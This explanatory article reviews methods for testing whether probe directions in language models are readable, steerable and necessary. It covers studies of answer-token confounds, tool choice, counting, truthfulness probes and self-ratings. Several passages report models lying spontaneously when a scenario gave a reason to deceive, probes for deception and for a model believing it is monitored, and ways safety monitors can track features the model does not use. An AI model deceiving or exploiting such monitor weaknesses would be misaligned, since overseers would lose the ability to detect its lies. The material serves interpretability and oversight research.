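With u_Yes and u_No as the output vectors of the two words, the logit gap between "Yes" and "No" is (u_Yes − u_No) · h. Adding αv to the last hidden state changes it by about

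α (u_Yes − u_No) · v

The question does not appear in this formula, so the same push applies to any yes/no question.

Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state represents the judgment that a request is harmful and the second represents the preference for "Yes", so that u_Yes − u_No = (0, 2). A probe fitted on "Is this request harmful?" has the direction v = (0.8, 0.6), which mixes the two. For a cake recipe, the logit gap between "Yes" and "No" is −1.6, which gives "Yes" a probability of 17% if we count only the two words. Steering with α = 3 adds 3 × (0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6) = 3.6 to the gap, which raises it to 2.0 and the probability of "Yes" to 88%. The whole change in the gap came from the second coordinate, so the new answer isn't evidence that the model now judges the recipe harmful. The same steering would also add 3.6 to the gap for "Is the Earth flat?"

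When v is added at an earlier layer, the formula gives only the direct part of its effect. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so v can persist to the end, but it also changes the outputs of the layers in between. When v is added late, it passes through few layers, so the direct part matters more.

The remedy is to steer under two prompts, one in which "Yes" means harmful and one in which "No" does. In both, the researcher measures how much steering raises the logit of the reply that means "harmful" relative to that of the other reply. If the effects of the meaning (m) and the token (t) simply add, the two results are m + t and m − t, so m is their average and t is half their difference, as with Jang and colleagues' results for A/B and B/A. The direction in the example gives +3.6 and −3.6, so m is 0. A direction that gave +3.0 and +1.0 would have an m of 2 and a t of 1.

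Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task works on a similar principle. The second result means little unless the model follows the swapped instruction without steering. A negated question is also needed to rule out the possibility that steering just makes the model more likely to agree.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found a case in which a general push towards "YES" explained the whole result. They added vectors for concepts such as "dust" to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states while the model read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought. With the strongest vectors at the first layer, the model seemed to detect them with 97.3% accuracy, after a correction for its usual preference for "NO". The vectors raised "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 logits on this question, but also by 3.22 logits on factual questions such as whether humans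 can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999.

The vectors were added only at the sentence's tokens, so their effect must have reached the answer position through attention. Steering at earlier tokens therefore does not necessarily avoid this problem.

Hahami and colleagues then designed tasks that a model could not solve through a uniform push towards one answer. In one task, they added vectors of different strengths to two sentences, and the model had to answer "1" or "2" to identify the sentence with the stronger vector. Each pair appeared twice with the strengths swapped, so a constant push towards "1" would help on one version and hurt on the other. Accuracy still reached 83%, though only for vectors added in early layers.

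Other models behave differently. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a similar control on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that steering tended to favour "no" in a Qwen and a Llama model. The size and even the direction of steering's effect on yes/no answers depend on the model and the set-up, so the result of an unrelated-question control on one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

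### Separating a choice from the name of the choice

A second control compares the steering direction with one that only raises the score of the target word. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for models choosing which software tool to call. They averaged the hidden states for two or three example requests per tool and steered with the difference between two tools' averages. In eight models, steering switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs, while random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs.

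At the last layer, the direction worked only by promoting the tool's name. When Wu and colleagues removed the part that lay along the tool names' output vectors, at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched. In the middle layers where steering had its largest advantage over simply promoting the name, 92% to 100% of the switches survived the same removal. (They examined the layers in detail in three models.)

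Steering at the last layer changes only the first token of a tool call, so it did not switch models between tools whose names start with the same token. Four tool names, including get_weather and get_news, began with "get", and none of the eight models switched between two of these tools. A weather request, for example, still produced get_weather. Stronger steering at a middle layer made the switch in 24 of 36 trials on Gemma 3 4B, but in only two on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen 3 4B. No random direction was tested at that strength.

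Choosing a tool is not a safety judgment, but the same comparison would work for a refusal or deception direction with little change. If a direction still changes the reply after its overlap with the answer tokens' output vectors is removed, it does more than directly promote those tokens from the point where it is added.

### Readable, steerable and necessary

Three properties of a direction are easy to confuse. A direction is readable if a probe along it predicts the label on new examples. It is steerable if adding it changes the model's behaviour more than adding a comparable control direction does. It is necessary if removing it changes the behaviour more than removing a comparable direction does.

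| Readable | Steerable | Necessary | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The information is present, but nothing shows that the model uses it here. The probe may still be a good detector. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The direction can influence the behaviour, but the model may normally rely on something else or on a second copy. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The behaviour depends on something along the direction, but more of it is not enough to produce the behaviour. |
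| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model probably uses something along the direction, which could be a judgment, a commitment or the answer token. |
| No | Yes | No | The direction can influence the behaviour but does not distinguish the examples at this position. |
| No | No | Yes | The removal may have damaged something that every example needs. |

The fourth row is the easiest to overrate, because u_Yes − u_No passes all three tests at the last layer even though it represents only the answer token. It predicts a yes/no reply, changes that reply when added and disrupts it when removed.

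Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found this pattern in a counting task. They asked six open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, how many identical items a sequence contained. A linear probe at the answer position predicted the count with an R² between 0.94 and 0.999 on held-out counts, but moving the hidden state along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer.

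They then took the subspace spanned by the output vectors of the answer tokens, which requires no fitting. To transplant it from a donor prompt with a different count, they computed

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

where P keeps only the part inside the subspace. For ablation, they replaced that part of the state with its average. These are the results at the last layer they tested:

| Part of the hidden state | Donor's first answer token appears after transplant | Original first token survives ablation |
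|---|---|---|
| Count direction | Never | 20 of 20 |
| Answer-token subspace | Always, in five of six models | 0 to 6 of 20 |
| Everything outside that subspace | Never | Not reported |

The part outside the subspace held 74% to 99% of the squared difference between the two states but carried none of the answers. In the sixth model, Gemma-4-26B, transplanting the subspace made the right digit more likely than the other digits, but the model wrote a non-digit token.

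The results were the same when the models only had to copy a number or look one up in a list, so the models use the subspace to write numbers in general. Dai and Fan also point out that intervening on the subspace is guaranteed to move the logits "by construction", since it consists of the vectors that produce them. When transplanting a late hidden state changes a model's reply, the cause may be only this direct effect on the logits.

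However, when Dai and Fan shifted the count along the count direction at every item in the sequence, halfway through the model, the answer moved in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift. So those three models used the count, but at earlier tokens and layers than the answer position near the end of the model.

A failure to steer is therefore evidence only about the place where steering was tried. Jayabahu's truth direction turned hardly any lies into truthful answers, but the steering acted only at the answer position, in a layer where the ally-fitted probe had already inverted. A fixed push towards "the bit is 1" might also help on some trials and hurt on others, so the effects could cancel out. Jayabahu therefore chose the sign of the push according to the true bit, but this ruled out cancellation only for trials where the bit was 0.

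### The best probe is not the best steering direction

Even in the right place, a good probe can be a poor direction for steering. Steering has to change whatever the model responds to, which may include noisy coordinates that a probe benefits from ignoring.

Suppose the average hidden states for true and false answers differ by Δμ = (2, 1), and within each class the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance, giving (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), so it relies almost entirely on the second coordinate. With normally distributed noise, its AUROC is about 0.94, compared with 0.81 for a probe along Δμ. Now suppose the model's behaviour depends on the first coordinate. A step of length 1 along the best probe moves that coordinate by 0.12, while the same length of step along Δμ moves it by 0.89, about seven times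 as far.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions that runs from one extreme to the other:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Σ is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. A small λ adjusts strongly for noise, and a very large λ recovers the direction of Δμ. They compared directions at equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more.

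In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference in means (Δμ) scored only 0.60 to 0.89. But Δμ was better for steering. Steering with the best truthfulness probe moved the model towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with Δμ. In a wider sweep, the best steering direction was at least as close to Δμ as the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

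The gap depends on the concept. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matching texts. The sentiment test measured the odds of positive against negative words, which a direction could shift directly. The truthfulness test compared the likelihood of whole answers, so a push on a single "Yes" or "No" could not plausibly explain its results.

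*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts linear probes to directions that have a large effect on later computation. This substantially improved steering, particularly in early and middle layers, while reducing the probes' median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of the information an ordinary probe uses evidently has little influence on the model, and most of it isn't needed for accurate prediction.

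### Reading a lie and preventing one at different tokens

For deception, the best token to probe may also differ from the best token for finding a steering direction. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told when a scenario only gave it a reason to deceive. Probes for the spontaneous lies reached an AUROC of 0.981 on the reply tokens but only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, where balanced accuracy was 0.530, barely above chance.

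For steering, the order reversed, and directions computed at the last prompt token worked best. Luikham used them to steer the model away from deception in scenarios where it had spontaneously made something up. The direction from instructed lies made 96.55% of those replies honest and the one from spontaneous lies 86.2%, compared with an average of 35% for six random directions. The sample is small (the percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios), and another language model judged which replies were honest. Random directions removed about a third of the lies, which suggests that many of the lies were easy to disrupt.

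This is the "No, Yes" case in the table, although Luikham did not test necessity. The model may not have decided to lie by the end of the prompt, which would leave little for a probe there to detect. A direction added throughout the reply can still make lying less likely.

The training data that give the best deception probe do not necessarily give the best steering direction. Probes trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed lies, while probes trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones. But the instructed direction was better at producing false statements in the spontaneous scenarios. It raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9. For lies of omission, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect, 87.8 against 75.5.

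### Steering before or after a question

Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its "yes" or "no", so the steering may have pushed the answer token directly. Another way to test for this is to steer only the earlier text and stop before the question.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) did this with models' ratings of their own states. They fitted probes for four concepts (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity), then asked the models during conversations to rate themselves from 0 to 9. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each as its first answer token. In Llama-3.2-3B, they steered along each probe at different points. The table shows how many points the rating changed from steering downwards to steering upwards.

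| Concept | Throughout | Only before the question | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering before the question moved the probe's score on the preceding reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations but barely changed three of the four ratings. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. Steering before the question did change the fourth rating, focus, but by only 0.05 points when it covered just the last reply before the question.

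The model's rating seems mostly not to depend on its earlier state. It is less clear what the rating does depend on, because steering from the question onwards also affects the position that produces the digit. The direction could influence a fresh assessment of the state, or it could make high digits more likely. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that a probe at that position may mix the state with the rating. They used the same 0–9 scale throughout. Repeating the steering with 0 as the happiest rating would separate the two explanations.

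A shift of a point or two in a rating means little without a comparison to random directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probe direction moved the ratings for interest, focus and impulsivity more than any of 20 random directions did, but seven of the 20 moved the wellbeing rating more than the probe direction did. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the probe direction had a larger effect than the random directions only for wellbeing, and random directions moved the other ratings by up to 3.96 points.

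The question also changes what a probe reads. Across eight models, asking for a rating moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it by the same amount. The deception probes that read a model's answer to "Did you lie?" may have a similar problem, because the question standardises the format but could also replace much of the state the researcher wanted to measure.

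### What ablation can miss

Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction, so it seems stricter than steering, but it can miss a direction the model uses if there is a second copy of the information. Suppose a model refuses whenever x + y is positive, and both coordinates are +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. Setting x to zero changes none of the replies, because y still gives the sum the same sign, even though the model was using x. Subtracting 3 from x would still stop the refusals, so x would look steerable but unnecessary.

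Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier ablation removed. Fitting a new probe after the ablation, as *Refit the Probe* recommends, helps detect both problems. If the new probe still succeeds, the information survived, and unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the model can do without it.

A positive result can come from general damage to the model. If a component normally lies between 8 and 12, removing it sets it to 0, a value the later layers may never have received, so the behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the label. Replacing the component with its average (10 in this example), as Dai and Fan did, removes the differences between examples and keeps the state closer to its normal range. Checking the model's performance on unrelated text also helps detect general damage.

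Random directions are a weaker control for ablation than for steering. Adding any two directions at equal strength changes the hidden state by the same amount. But in a state of 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of the squared length, about 0.02%, so ablating it changes almost nothing. A fairer control would remove a similar amount of activity, or components that do a similar job. Epifantsev and colleagues' experiment used random attention heads instead.

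In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features of which only a few are active at once, to Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the features by importance to Bürger and colleagues' truth probe and, separately, by importance to the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features important to both changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features important only to the probe and 1% for random features.

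Removing the features that mattered only to the probe changed its score. A monitor could therefore respond strongly to something that the model's answer hardly depends on. The monitor can still be accurate, but its score can change while the behaviour stays the same, or the other way round.

### Two proposals for testing necessity

Two researchers proposed in 2026, in posts on online forums, that safety probes should have to pass an ablation test. The first proposal treats detecting a behaviour, steering it and silencing it as separate jobs. Its experiments removed class-mean and logistic directions for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear):

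| Behaviour and model | Class-mean direction removed | Logistic direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama-3 | Behaviour falls | Behaviour falls |
| Refusal, Gemma-2 | Refusals rise by 3 points | Behaviour falls |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3 | Behaviour falls | No effect |
| Refusal, Mistral-7B | Fails, and the probe is at chance (0.49) | Fails at three of four checkpoints |

Neither fitting method works better in every case. The proposed explanation for Gemma is that the class-mean direction included an irrelevant difference between the two groups, such as sentence length or tone. After the researcher removed the direction of greatest variation within the classes and refitted, ablation lowered refusals by 17 points.

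This suggests a rule for choosing between the two versions of the class-mean direction. The rule is to use the original version if their cosine is at least 0.80 and the corrected one otherwise, then to ablate the chosen direction and raise an alarm if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour includes zero. In 22 test cases, following the rule led to a working direction in all 17 where one existed and to an alarm in the other five. But the researcher chose the threshold on those same cases, so this doesn't show how well the rule would work on new ones.

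The second proposal is a checklist whose default verdict is "insufficient evidence". To pass, a probe has to beat a classifier that uses only simple features of the text, and its direction has to outperform matched controls in both steering and ablation. The checklist came out of work on a probe meant to detect whether a model thinks it is being monitored. That probe's AUROC was 1.00, but deleting one tag from the prompt lowered it to 0.50, while deleting a random passage of the same length made little difference.

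To check that a good direction could pass the tests, the researcher tried a refusal direction of the kind Arditi and colleagues found. On harmful and harmless prompts with the same trigger words, it reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for the text baseline. Removing it lowered the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction lowered it by only 2 points. This is clear evidence that the direction was necessary for some refusals, even though random directions are a weak control. More than half of the refusals remained, so the model had other ways to refuse.

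Steering gave a more mixed result. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate to 98%, which was 34 to 50 points higher than with any control. Subtracting it changed the rate by only 18 points, about as much as a direction at right angles to it (17 points). The direction therefore failed the checklist's strictest test for steering but passed the one for necessity. The evidence comes from one model, and the researcher picked the best of five layers using the same score that the post reports.

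Neither proposal includes a change of reply format. If a model answers only "Yes" or "No", the difference between the output vectors for those two words could pass both sets of checks at the last layer. A rule that recognises refusals by their wording could also miscount replies that open like a refusal and then answer, as most of Kazei's steered replies did. Repeating the ablation with a lettered option for "I decline" would test whether the model needs the direction to refuse or only to produce the usual words of a refusal.
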